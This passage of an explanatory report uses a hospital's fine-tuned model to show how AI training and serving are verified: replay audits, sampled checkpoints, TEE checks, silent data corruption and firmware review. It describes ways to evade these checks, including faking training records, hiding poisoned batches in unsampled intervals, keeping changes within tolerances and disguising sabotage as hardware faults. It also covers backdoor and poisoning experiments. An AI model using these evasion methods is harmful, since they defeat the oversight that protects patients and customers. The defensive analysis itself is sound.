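The 90% is also an assumption. It is reasonable for a letter from a completely different model, but a single letter may be too short to reveal a slight loss of precision. The hospital can pool evidence from many letters if the provider alters all of them, but if only one in a hundred is altered, the other 99 dilute that evidence.

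This assumes that the provider can't tell which letters the hospital will recheck. The hospital should choose them at random after receiving them, and should not send the provider a special request that reveals the choice.

### The second machine

A replay only shows that two machines agree. As with fast16, a second server from the same provider may run the same altered software as the first, and Token-DiFR would then measure almost no disagreement.

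The threshold can be wrong for the same reason. If the hospital measures normal disagreement on a server that somebody has already tampered with, the test will count the disagreement caused by tampering as normal.

This conflicts with the finding that Token-DiFR works best when both sides use the same GPU and software. The hospital can get most of the benefit by using the same model of GPU in its own building or from an unrelated company, with software it installs itself. Flawed firmware from NVIDIA would still affect both machines. A different make of GPU would help with that, but the differences that occur without tampering would be larger and the test would need more text.

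The records also have to be independent, so the hospital should keep its own copies of the notes, the seeds and the letters as the wards received them. If it replays letters from the provider's log, it will miss any change that somebody made to a letter after the server logged it.

TensorCommitments and zero-knowledge proofs make independent checking cheaper because the hospital can do it on an ordinary computer that the provider has never touched. The hospital still has to get the checking program from someone other than the provider, or at least have someone else read the code.

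## Can a training run be verified?

The hospital can replay a letter because the model's weights stay the same while it writes. Fine-tuning keeps changing the weights, so there is no stable hash to compare with. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne consider integrity much harder to verify during training than when a model is in use.

Training happens in steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples, say 32 of the hospital's old letters, and measures how badly the model predicts their words. It then calculates the *gradients*, or how much a small change to each weight would affect that error, and adjusts the weights a little to reduce it. A run of 1,000 steps produces 1,000 slightly different models, and an alteration at step 300 affects all the later models.

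The hospital can't look up the right answer, but it can check the working. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe each step as

(state before, batch) → state after

An auditor who has the earlier state and the batch can redo the step and see whether it leads to the recorded result.

### What the record has to contain

Redoing a training step requires more than the weights. The *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also keeps state from earlier steps. AdamW, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, and two models with identical weights but different averages will have different weights after the next step. According to Xia and colleagues, a usable checkpoint also needs the state of the random number generator, the step count, the position in the data and the position in the schedule that sets the *learning rate*, which determines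 how large each change is.

Before the run, the hospital hashes the base model, the training code, the settings and its collection of letters. During the run, the provider saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and links it to the previous one:

new record = hash(previous record, checkpoint, batches used, settings)

This works like the register in measured boot. The provider signs each record and sends it to the hospital immediately, so altering checkpoint 7 a week later would create a mismatch with the hospital's copies.

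The chain therefore reveals whether a storage administrator has swapped in a poisoned checkpoint or a job has resumed from the wrong file after a crash. If the hospital has put its letters in a hash tree, an auditor can also confirm that every recorded batch came from that collection.

But a provider can hash a checkpoint that it made up, so the chain doesn't show that anyone did the training. It also can't reveal harmful material that was in the hospital's collection from the start. Suppose a clerk slipped 50 letters with wrong doses into the archive before anyone hashed it. Every hash would match, and every replayed step would agree with the record. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases. Better filtering may not help either. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though it knew exactly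 how the attack worked.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the weights, gradients, optimiser state, seeds and batches at every step, but expect storage to become a major bottleneck. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the two averages AdamW keeps for each weight add 56 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Saving both at each of 1,000 steps would take 70 terabytes. Saving them every 20 steps would take 3.5 terabytes, but the auditor might then have to redo 20 steps to check one. The hospital could reduce storage much further with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on.

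### From proof-of-learning to exact replay

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) was meant to show who had done the work of training a model by redoing parts of the run. The trainer saves intermediate states, and the verifier reruns some of the intervals between them, starting with those in which the weights changed most. Honest reruns can differ slightly, so the verifier accepts any result that is close enough to the saved state.

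Other researchers soon found ways to fake such a record. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) assumes an attacker who has the finished weights and can modify the training data. The attacker can then look for examples that move the weights to match a false history. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes records that pass despite containing an impossible update, and valid records that take less computing than honest training.

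The tolerance for small differences was part of the problem. If a verifier lets a weight be off by 0.01 after each interval, someone who uses the whole allowance in the same direction every time can move the weight by 1 over 100 intervals. If the verifier always checks the largest changes, a cheat also knows to keep each change small.

In 2023 the question shifted from who had trained a model to whether its reported training history was true, which is closer to what the hospital wants to know. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers a developer who did train the model but misreports the data or settings. It proposes that the developer commit to the batches and settings before training starts, without knowing how the verifier will check them. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend this to *reinforcement learning*, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task,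 because much of the data doesn't exist until the run is under way.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines checks that need little computing with retraining, which needs so much that the verifier can do it for only a few segments of the run. The verifier looks for odd jumps in the model's error and in the distance the weights moved between checkpoints, then retrains suspicious segments. It divides the gap between the retrained and original weights by the distance the weights moved in that segment, so a gap of 0.05 after a move of 5 is a 1% error.

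*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to verify training without a tolerance for small differences between runs. In an *optimistic* scheme, people accept the trainer's result unless an auditor who repeats the run objects. This works well only if honest runs match exactly, so the trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds the intermediate results, which removes most of the tiny differences between results from different GPUs.

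Numbers near a rounding boundary can still round to different values. If the trainer gets 0.1499 and the auditor gets 0.1501, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.1 and 0.2. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such numbers, and the auditor rounds them the same way. With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical results for an image model with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2 with 117 million.

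Exact matches also let disputes be settled with little computation. Suppose two sides start from the same weights but disagree after 1,024 steps. They compare hashes for step 512. If the hashes match, the first disagreement is in the second half of the run; otherwise, it is in the first half. They keep halving the range this way, and after ten comparisons they have found the first disputed step. A referee has to rerun only that step.

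### Fifty intervals out of a thousand

An auditor who lacks the resources to repeat the whole run has to rely on a sample. Suppose the record divides the run into 1,000 intervals between checkpoints. As with the fingerprints of answers, the provider has to commit first, here by handing over the complete record. The auditor then picks 50 intervals at random and reruns them.

If one interval is altered, the auditor catches it with a probability of 50/1,000, or 5%. If twenty are altered, the chance of catching at least one is

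1 − (950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 931/981) ≈ 65%

To reach 95%, the auditor would have to rerun about 140 intervals in the second case and 950 in the first.

A provider that wants to save money has to skip a lot of training, so a small sample will probably expose it. But a saboteur may need to tamper with only one interval. If he replaces the weights at the end of interval 300 and the provider's software then trains correctly from the false checkpoint, the other 999 intervals all pass. The auditor should therefore also run the checks that need little compute on all 1,000 intervals, since a crude replacement might cause a sudden jump in the weights or in the model's error.

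If the auditor only has to convince itself, it can draw the sample with its own random numbers. To convince others, it can use a public source that publishes a new random value after the provider has sealed the record, as Xia and colleagues propose. Their prototype used the auditor's own random numbers.

### Checking a large job with a small TEE

The hospital's Blackwell server can run the whole fine-tuning job in a confidential virtual machine, with measurements that cover the code, settings and data. A service that fine-tunes closed models may not offer this, and it won't give customers the weights to replay the run themselves. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system designed for such services. It needs a TEE only for the checking, and one on an ordinary processor is enough.

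AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps. The provider trains on normal GPUs, stores the numbers that pass from one block to the next, and sends their hashes to the customer. After the run, the customer chooses some blocks, and a TEE at the provider recomputes them. The TEE in the experiments had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole model but enough for a block. The weights stay with the provider, and the customer learns only whether the blocks passed.

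The provider calculates the hashes, but it can't choose them freely. The output of each block is the input of the next, so a false value in one place causes a mismatch somewhere else. The chain of blocks begins with the customer's data and a hash of the base model that the provider published before it had the contract.

In tests with 2,048 training examples, AFTUNE slowed the fine-tuning of Qwen3-14B by 11% to 28% and of Llama-3.1-8B by 18% to 36%, depending on block size. The records for Qwen3-14B took up 179 to 304 gigabytes. These tests used a simpler optimiser than AdamW. In one comparison on the Llama model, switching to AdamW raised the slowdown from 21% to 33%.

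For one way of dividing the Llama run, Jin and colleagues calculated these chances of detection:

| What the provider did | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skipped a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaced a tenth of the training examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaced a tenth of the training examples | 10%, all where data enters the model | 97.8% |
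| Altered a tenth of the weights | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

The 97.8% is less impressive than it looks because the settings imply 128 blocks, and data enters only 16 of them. Checking a tenth of all blocks is therefore enough to cover about 13 of those 16. In the last row, the alteration affects a single block, so the customer finds it only if they happen to check that block.

The checks are also slow. The TEE took about 48 seconds to check each block of the Llama run, so checking all 128 one after another would take an hour and 43 minutes, for a training run that lasted 76 seconds. Several TEEs can share the work, and the checks don't occupy the GPUs.

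AFTUNE tolerates small numerical differences, a tolerance that weakened proof-of-learning. Jin and colleagues found that planting a backdoor required changes to the weights that were orders of magnitude larger than the normal error. But they made each change all at once, and an attacker might spread a change over many blocks. They also assume that the TEE is sound, although the TEE depends on the Intel technologies that TEE.fail broke.

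*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the TEE a larger role. Its design is for *differentially private* training, which limits how much any single record can influence the model and adds random noise to each update. This would suit a hospital that doesn't want its model to reveal anything about individual patients. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might secretly leave it out.

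In this design, the GPUs calculate the gradients and limit the influence of each record. The TEE keeps the official copy of the model, adds the noise, updates the weights and recomputes a random selection of the GPUs' results. It also keeps a running total of the differences it accepts on the steps it checks, which limits how far small errors can add up. On language-model tasks, training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than the same private training without checks. Training entirely inside the processor's TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

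The checks are designed to catch frequent cheating. Ge and colleagues tested the case of a company that wants a more accurate model than its privacy promise allows, and found that fewer than 50 false steps, under 1% of the run, brought it little or no benefit. This may not hold for sabotage, because someone who wants to plant a backdoor or a dosage error might need only a few steps. Privacy-protecting training also limits each record's influence, which restricts the damage a false step can do, and ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit.

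### Runs that repeat exactly

The hospital has its own weights and letters, so it can replay parts of the run on a machine it controls, without relying on a TEE at the provider. Xia and colleagues built ReplayAudit for this situation. The provider runs the GPU calculations in a fixed order, and the auditor accepts only a result that matches the replay bit for bit.

In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers planted three violations in a run of 100 steps: a false error figure at step 19, a false report of how far the weights had moved at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps to replay, mostly from those with unusual reports. The first seven passed. At step 35, the provider had reported that the weights did not move, but the replay showed that they did. The auditor stopped there, and separate targeted checks caught the other two violations. Training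 took about six minutes and the audit took about two and a half.

Concentrating checks on unusual reports helps only if cheating makes the reports look unusual. In one experiment on a smaller model, the provider multiplied the learning rate by four at five steps. To have a 90% chance of selecting an altered step, the auditor needed 12 checks instead of the 37 needed with a purely random draw, and the audit took about half as long. When the provider instead skipped five updates, the reports for those steps looked ordinary. The auditor then needed 46 checks, and the audit took 38% longer than with a random draw. The researchers calculated these numbers knowing which steps had been altered, which a real auditor would not know.

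Making training exactly replayable took the provider 13.4% to 49.9% longer at 7 billion parameters, with the largest increase for long texts. Nearly all of the slowdown came from fixing the order of calculation, while hashing and saving added less than 1%. The auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider. Under those conditions, all 2,100 replayed steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters matched exactly.

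A flaw in that type of GPU could affect both machines. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a training run that anyone can replay on different hardware, including ordinary processors and Apple computers. Gensyn, where the researchers work, wrote a library of operations that round the same way on all of this hardware. The researchers trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters from scratch on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs for 29.5 days. They published the data, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can redo the work of all 48 GPUs on one device by doing each GPU's part in turn.

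The training ran about five times slower than an optimised version would have. The researchers also stored many numbers at 8 bits to save time, and the model predicted text somewhat less well than a 16-bit version trained on the same data. At the speed reported for a single server, one of its GPUs would need about 2.4 years to replay all 400 billion tokens, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. Until the volunteers have checked every step, an alteration could go undetected. The checks also rely on Gensyn's library, which the paper describes as proprietary, so someone independent should check the library too.

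Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, look for a compromise that takes less computation. They combine quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour during training with occasional replays, and report minimal overhead on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their method can also be used to check whether a particular example was in the training data. The hospital could use this to test the provider's claim that it trained only on the hospital's letters.

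### What changes for the largest models

These demonstrations are close in size to the hospital's job but far smaller than the largest training runs. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 GPUs for 100 days. Rerunning 5% of the intervals would occupy all 10,000 GPUs for five days, or 500 GPUs for 100 days. If the model has a trillion weights, each checkpoint, including AdamW's averages, takes up about 10 terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints take up about 10 petabytes.

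The auditor also needs somewhere to do the work, since the developer won't send its weights and data to a stranger's machines and the auditor has little reason to trust the developer's. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how rival states could check each other's large training runs. They propose partial reruns on clusters that both sides can secure. The open problems they list include building such clusters and recognising data and code designed to fool a partial rerun. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress on these problems.

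Sampling can also easily miss a small amount of poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that the 250 documents from Anthropic's backdoor experiment were about 1,150 tokens each, which adds up to roughly 6% of one large batch in the OPEN-1B run. An attacker could fit them all into a single interval and leave them out of the record. An auditor who reruns 5% of the intervals would miss them 95% of the time. However, a backdoor inserted that way might not survive the rest of the training.

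Reinforcement learning makes verification harder because the provider has to record each of the model's attempts as it happens. The auditor must then check both that the right version of the model produced each attempt and that the update used it correctly. INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC for the first check, but detecting a false update would require a separate replay.

### Keeping the old checkpoints

Checkpoints are also useful long after the run. Suppose the hospital discovers that its model recommends a discontinued drug, and traces the problem to a poisoned batch at step 640. If it saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, it can return to step 600, remove the batch and repeat the training from there. This *rollback* requires checkpoints that contain the complete training state as well as the weights. If the hospital doesn't know when the problem began, it can test each checkpoint for it.

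Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing every checkpoint during development and keeping signed records of its data sources, settings and test results. They also recommend logging each change to the training data, so that investigators can trace any poison they later find. Old checkpoints may become more informative as researchers develop new methods for examining them. Banerjee and Aarne know of no current technique for detecting some of the newest kinds of poisoning.

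They warn that many such measures slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them, and they doubt that market incentives alone will change this. Storage costs money every month and may never bring a benefit. A rollback can also mean withdrawing a model that people use every day and paying for part of the training again. The manager who has to order the rollback may have approved the model, and so may be reluctant to withdraw it.

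The hospital trains on patient records, and keeping them for a future audit may conflict with a duty to delete them. If it deletes even one record, nobody can replay the training step that used it.

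## How is sabotage told apart from faulty hardware and ordinary bugs?

Suppose the hospital replays one step of its fine-tuning and gets different weights from the ones the provider recorded. Somebody may have tampered with the run, but a worn-out chip or a bug in the training program could cause the same mismatch. To judge which is more likely, the hospital needs to know how often accidental errors happen and what they look like.

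### How often do chips miscalculate?

*Silent data corruption* is a wrong result that faulty hardware produces without raising an error. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them, and it attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. It attributed only six of the 419 (1.4%) to silent data corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025).

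Hardware problems interrupted Meta's run about once every four hours. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of ByteDance's GPUs, states that hardware failed every 2.78 hours in that run, but that figure counts all 466 interruptions, including planned ones.

A count of interruptions also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looked for such errors while ByteDance trained its models. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 cases on 13 GPUs, and only three of the 18 had caused a visible failure.

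This works out to one case per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days, close to Google's estimate of one every week or two for its Gemini models. The hospital's eight GPUs would have one about every 28 years.

But the errors are concentrated on a few machines. All the faults that Lei and colleagues found recurred on the same GPUs, some within seconds and others after days. In a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, all of which *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) traces to seven servers. Most hospitals would therefore never see such an error, but one that rented a defective GPU might see many.

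Providers can't easily screen out these GPUs in advance. Of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tracked, only a quarter failed in tests before deployment, and 40% began to fail around a year into service. Some gave a wrong result every time the researchers replayed the job that had exposed them, and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. The GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked normal.

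Software has silent errors too. *Ekka* (2026) collected 90 of them from two popular serving programs, including 48 from vLLM, which the hospital uses. A bug in vLLM is therefore an obvious possible cause when a letter looks wrong, though these counts don't show how often such bugs affect letters.

### What a fault does to a model

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests. They trained the same model on each faulty server and on a healthy one, with all calculations in a fixed order, so any difference had to come from the fault. In a single step, the error in the gradients was never more than about 5% of their size. In pretraining, the model's loss (its average error at predicting text) stayed about the same, but its weights drifted away from those of the model trained on the healthy server. Fine-tuning also went normally on most of the servers, but on a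 few the loss suddenly jumped, and in some cases this ruined the model.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that deliberately planted errors caused brief jumps in the loss, lasting changes to the weights, and invalid numbers that spread through the model. Recomputing the latest step whenever an update looked suspicious prevented most of the harm in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the errors with the largest immediate effect aren't always the most harmful, because some fade as training continues while others bias every later update.

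The loss is therefore an unreliable sign of tampering. When Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a training run by up to 10%, the loss at first differed by less than 5% from that of an untouched run, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. This suggests that noise added during training can be much harder to spot than Banerjee and Aarne expect. They expect random noise in a model's weights to show up clearly when compared with the developer's logs, which may be true of a finished model.

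### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic had three bugs in the systems that serve its Claude models in August and September 2025. Its engineers controlled the whole service and had no reason to suspect an attacker, and they still needed weeks to find the causes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes what went wrong:

- From 5 August, some short requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load made it worse on 29 August, and at the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16%.
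- On 25 August, Anthropic installed a wrong setting on some servers with Google's TPU chips. The model occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious mistakes in computer code.
- At about the same time, new code for choosing the next token exposed an old bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The most likely token sometimes vanished from the list of candidates. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug, and Anthropic removed it because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

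Anthropic's usual tests missed these bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed from chip to chip. The compiler bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the answers that users complained about.

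User complaints led Anthropic to the bugs. In early August the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic began investigating only late in the month, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but the engineers didn't immediately connect the spike with that day's load-balancing change.

A saboteur who altered 0.8% of answers would be at least as hard to notice. Suppose doctors complain about 2% of genuine letters and 4% of altered ones. Out of 10,000 genuine letters, they would be expected to complain about 200. If 0.8% of the letters were altered, the expected number would rise to 201.6, but chance alone typically moves the actual number by about 14 in either direction. If 16% were altered, the expected number would still be only 232.

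A saboteur can also choose whom to affect. Anthropic's routing tended to keep sending a user to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than average. On a large service, 0.8% of the traffic could be every request from one hospital, and tampering with all of it would barely change the provider's overall figures.

Anthropic says that bugs alone caused the problems and that it never lowers quality because of demand. The company had little to gain from describing its mistakes in such detail, but customers could not check either claim themselves.

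### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and there is a cheap way to check it. Take two small matrices:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The columns of the product add up to 62 and 72. These sums, called *checksums*, can be predicted without the product. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying (4, 6) by B gives

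4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62

4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

If a faulty chip turns the 22 into 32, the second column adds up to 82 and the check fails. Any single wrong entry makes the check fail.

But two errors can cancel out. If someone changes 22 to 23 and 50 to 49, the second column still adds up to 72. Checking the rows as well would catch this, because they would add up to 42 and 92 instead of 41 and 93. A saboteur who knows about both checks can change all four numbers so that the rows are (20, 21) and (42, 51), which leaves every row and column sum correct.

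The remedy is to add up a secret random selection of rows, a method known as Freivalds' algorithm. The verifier tosses a coin for each row and writes 1 to include it or 0 to leave it out. For (1, 0), the verifier takes only the first row of A, (1, 2), and multiplies it by B to get (19, 22). The first row of the saboteur's product is (19, 23), so the check fails. It also fails for (0, 1) but passes for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a single trial catches the change half the time.

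Each trial has at least a one-in-two chance of catching a wrong product. Suppose coin flips have already decided which rows to include, except for one row that contains a wrong entry. Including that row or leaving it out gives different total errors in the wrong entry's column, so at most one of the two choices can make the errors there cancel. Each new trial at least halves the chance of a miss, so after 20 trials that chance is less than one in a million.

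Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, whereas one trial of the check takes about 50 million simple operations. As with the other random checks, the provider must commit to the product before it learns the selection.

The verifier also has to allow for rounding. If the prediction is 72 and untampered runs give values from 71.95 to 72.05, a saboteur can add 0.04 to an entry without failing the check. Lei and colleagues reduced this problem by summing the numbers inside the GPU at 32-bit precision, before they are rounded to 16 bits. Checks on the rounded numbers were equally reliable only when errors were about 10,000 times larger. When a sum looks suspicious, their system repeats part of the multiplication and reports a fault only if the results differ in at least one bit.

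This system also compares calculations that training already performs twice. In ten runs on each of eight machines with known faults, it detected all eight, while the vendor's diagnostic tests found two. In production it slowed training by 0.86%.

These checks can find broken chips, but they run on the same GPUs as the training, so they give little protection against someone who can change the software. They also can't show that B holds the right weights, so the hospital still needs its own copy or hash of the model.

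### Memory errors that another customer causes

Attackers can deliberately cause some hardware faults. In a *Rowhammer* attack, one program accesses memory in a way that flips bits belonging to another program. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first such attack on an NVIDIA GPU. The attack flipped bits in the weights of AI models, which reduced the models' accuracy by up to 80%. A later attack, GPUBreach, used flipped bits to gain control of the whole system.

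The usual defence is to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small errors. According to *GPUThor* (2026), this has been enough against the four earlier attacks on GPUs, which flipped only tens of bits in each section of memory. But *GPUThor* presents a stronger attack that targets GPUs with ECC on. Providers should still use ECC, but can no longer rely on it alone.

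The hospital is less exposed to GPUHammer than customers who rent a share of a GPU. It rents the whole server, so no other customer's program runs on its GPUs. Those GPUs also use a different type of memory from the GDDR6 on which GPUHammer worked.

A flipped bit looks the same whether an attacker or faulty hardware caused it. Lei and colleagues found a GPU on which a single bit of a stored number had changed without triggering error correction (ECC), and the cause was defective memory. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to find out who else was using the GPU at the time, which normally only the provider knows.

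### What points to intent?

Exact replay separates broken hardware from other causes. When training goes wrong at ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues split the GPUs into two halves, give both the same data and compare hashes of the results. They then narrow the difference to a single GPU, and have found 40 defective ones this way. This works only if training is exactly repeatable. They report that making training repeatable slows each step by less than 0.01%, far less than the slowdown Xia and colleagues measured. The difference may be because ByteDance wrote its own fixed-order versions of several operations.

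If both halves give the same wrong result, the cause is probably in the software or the data. A deliberate bug runs exactly like an accidental one, so a replay can't show whether somebody put it there on purpose. The hospital has to look at the circumstances to find out.

| What to look at | Faulty chip | Ordinary bug | Possible sign of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it recurs | On one GPU, whichever customer uses it | On every machine with the same software and settings | Only in the hospital's jobs, even after they move to other machines |
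| When it happens | At irregular times, often more frequently as the chip gets worse | From the day of a software update | Before and after an audit but not during it, or only during one person's shifts |
| What goes wrong | Numbers at positions that match the chip's layout | Whatever the faulty code handles, such as long requests | Letters about one drug, in fluent and plausible language |
| Software hashes | As expected | As expected for the faulty version | A version that nobody approved |

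These signs are inferred from how innocent faults behave, and too few cases of sabotage are known to test them. Each sign can also mislead. In a case reported by Salpekar and colleagues, a faulty server caused a sudden jump in 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion, all in one part of one layer, a pattern that looks like a precise attack. An error can also disappear during an inspection without anyone hiding it. When Zheng and colleagues added monitoring code to two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, and Anthropic's compiler bug behaved in much the same way.

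The position of the errors is better evidence of a hardware fault when it matches the hardware's layout. On one GPU, Lei and colleagues found wrong numbers at regular intervals across a matrix, usually four in a row, and traced them to a single calculating unit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports similar patterns in a large simulation of GPU faults. It also reports that most corrupted numbers had more than one wrong bit, so a crude saboteur who flipped one bit in each number would produce a pattern unusual for a hardware fault.

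Subversion is easier to tell from a fault than sabotage is. A broken chip might make a letter the model writes worse or turn it into nonsense, but it is very unlikely to make the model recommend one company's drug in well-written sentences. A saboteur who only wants the model to perform worse doesn't need such coherent output, so the damage can look more like a fault.

Unapproved software is probably the strongest evidence of the four, but it can be an honest mistake. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that staff stopped training jobs by hand 9,582 times in three months, mostly to change code or try new settings, so one more change would hardly stand out. The investigator has to ask who made the change and whether that person can explain it. Even then, people may disagree, as ByteDance and its former intern did.

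Because accidental errors are much more common than sabotage, even good evidence of sabotage may leave it unlikely. If one in 1,000 unexplained errors is sabotage, and the hospital finds a pattern 20 times as likely with sabotage as without it, the chance of sabotage is still only about 2%.

A careful saboteur would exploit this by imitating a fault. He could keep the errors small and irregular, confine them to one GPU, preferably one that has already caused trouble, and stop whenever someone starts a replay. Few people would be surprised if the cause was never found. For example, one GPU at ByteDance set off six warnings in a month, and the standard diagnostic tools could not reproduce the problem.

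Imitating a fault also limits what a saboteur can achieve. Operators usually respond to a suspected fault by moving the job to another machine and returning to an earlier checkpoint, which also removes the sabotage if it affected only the original machine. If the problem continues after the hospital's job moves to new hardware, a broken chip becomes a much less likely explanation.

The hospital can therefore protect its model before it knows the cause, but it should first save the checkpoint, the data for the failed step, the software hashes and a record of which GPU did the work. Restarting the machine too early can destroy some of this evidence. When Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU with a known memory fault, it passed every test, but the fault came back a month later. A restart would also erase any tampering done only in memory.

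## Who checks the hardware, the firmware and the staff?

An investigator who suspects sabotage needs to know who replaced a part, who approved a firmware update and who had access to the machine at the time. The provider usually keeps the records of this and employs the people named in them, so the hospital needs some assurance about the provider's equipment and staff. The first chance to tamper with the hospital's server comes before it reaches the data centre.

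### From the factory to the shredder

At the factory, the manufacturer can record the serial number of every part in the hospital's server and sign the list. A GPU can also confirm its identity with its built-in private key, but a power supply may have only a label, which is easy to copy.

Numbered seals show whether someone has opened the case during transport, provided the manufacturer sends the numbers separately. A skilled attacker may be able to copy a seal. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes an extra protection: the server won't start until the customer enters a secret that only the customer and the manufacturer know. This stops a thief from starting the server, but someone could still attach a device to the circuit board while the power is off.

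Whoever receives the server should therefore open it, compare the parts with the signed list and the boards with the manufacturer's photographs, and look for anything extra. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for companies that develop the most advanced models, calls for tests for counterfeit parts and signs of tampering, and for background checks on the people who develop the components. After the inspection, the provider installs firmware from the vendor and compares the firmware's measurements with the reference values before connecting the server to customers' networks.

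Repairs are harder to check because a legitimate repair looks much like an attack. Suppose GPU 5 fails and a technician replaces it. The new GPU will have a different identity and perhaps different firmware, as would a compromised replacement. The provider should write a repair order before anyone opens the server and sign a new parts list after the repair. The hospital can set its key broker to withhold the key until the broker has both the order and the signed list.

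When the provider discards a drive, it has to erase the encryption key or shred the drive, because drives keep their data without power. It should also remove each discarded part from the list, so that nobody can put it back into service under its old identity.

### What can an inspector see in a chip?

X-rays and photographs can reveal an extra component on a board or a chip in the wrong package, but they don't show what a finished processor does. An H100 GPU has 80 billion transistors. To examine them, a laboratory has to strip the chip layer by layer. Because this destroys the chip, the laboratory can examine only a sample of a large delivery and will probably miss a single altered GPU. A factory can also change the trace impurities that control how a transistor conducts without changing the visible layout, so the alteration may not show even under a good microscope.

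Testing the chip can expose a crude alteration, but a hidden circuit could stay inactive until it receives one particular 64-bit number. A tester who tried a billion numbers per second would need about 585 years to try them all.

A customer can depend less on any one factory by using equipment from two. For traffic between data centres, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Doing the same for GPUs would mean running the work twice on different makes, which would produce numerical differences.

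### Firmware that outsiders can read

A mistake in the root of trust undermines every later check, so some companies have published their designs to let outsiders look for mistakes. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip, and Caliptra is an open-source component that chip makers can build into their own processors.

A published design still doesn't prove that the factory built that design, and checking the finished chip runs into the problems above. The first code a root of trust runs is usually permanent, which Ruiloba Portilla notes makes it harder to tamper with but harder to fix, so reviewers need to find its mistakes before the factory makes the chip.

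Most other firmware is secret, so customers have to rely on reviewers who have seen it. According to Dark Reading's *OCP Launches SAFE to Standardize Firmware Audits*, only some customers used to see the results of such reviews. In 2023 the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data-centre designs, introduced S.A.F.E., a common procedure for reviewing firmware and publishing the results. In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe how their firm, NCC Group, carries out the procedure.

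The vendor chooses and pays an approved reviewer, and gives it technical documents, circuit diagrams and access to engineers. The reviewer first works out who might attack the device and how. The review can then have up to three scopes, each of which builds on the one before:

- Scope 1 looks for flaws in a single component, often by reading its source code.
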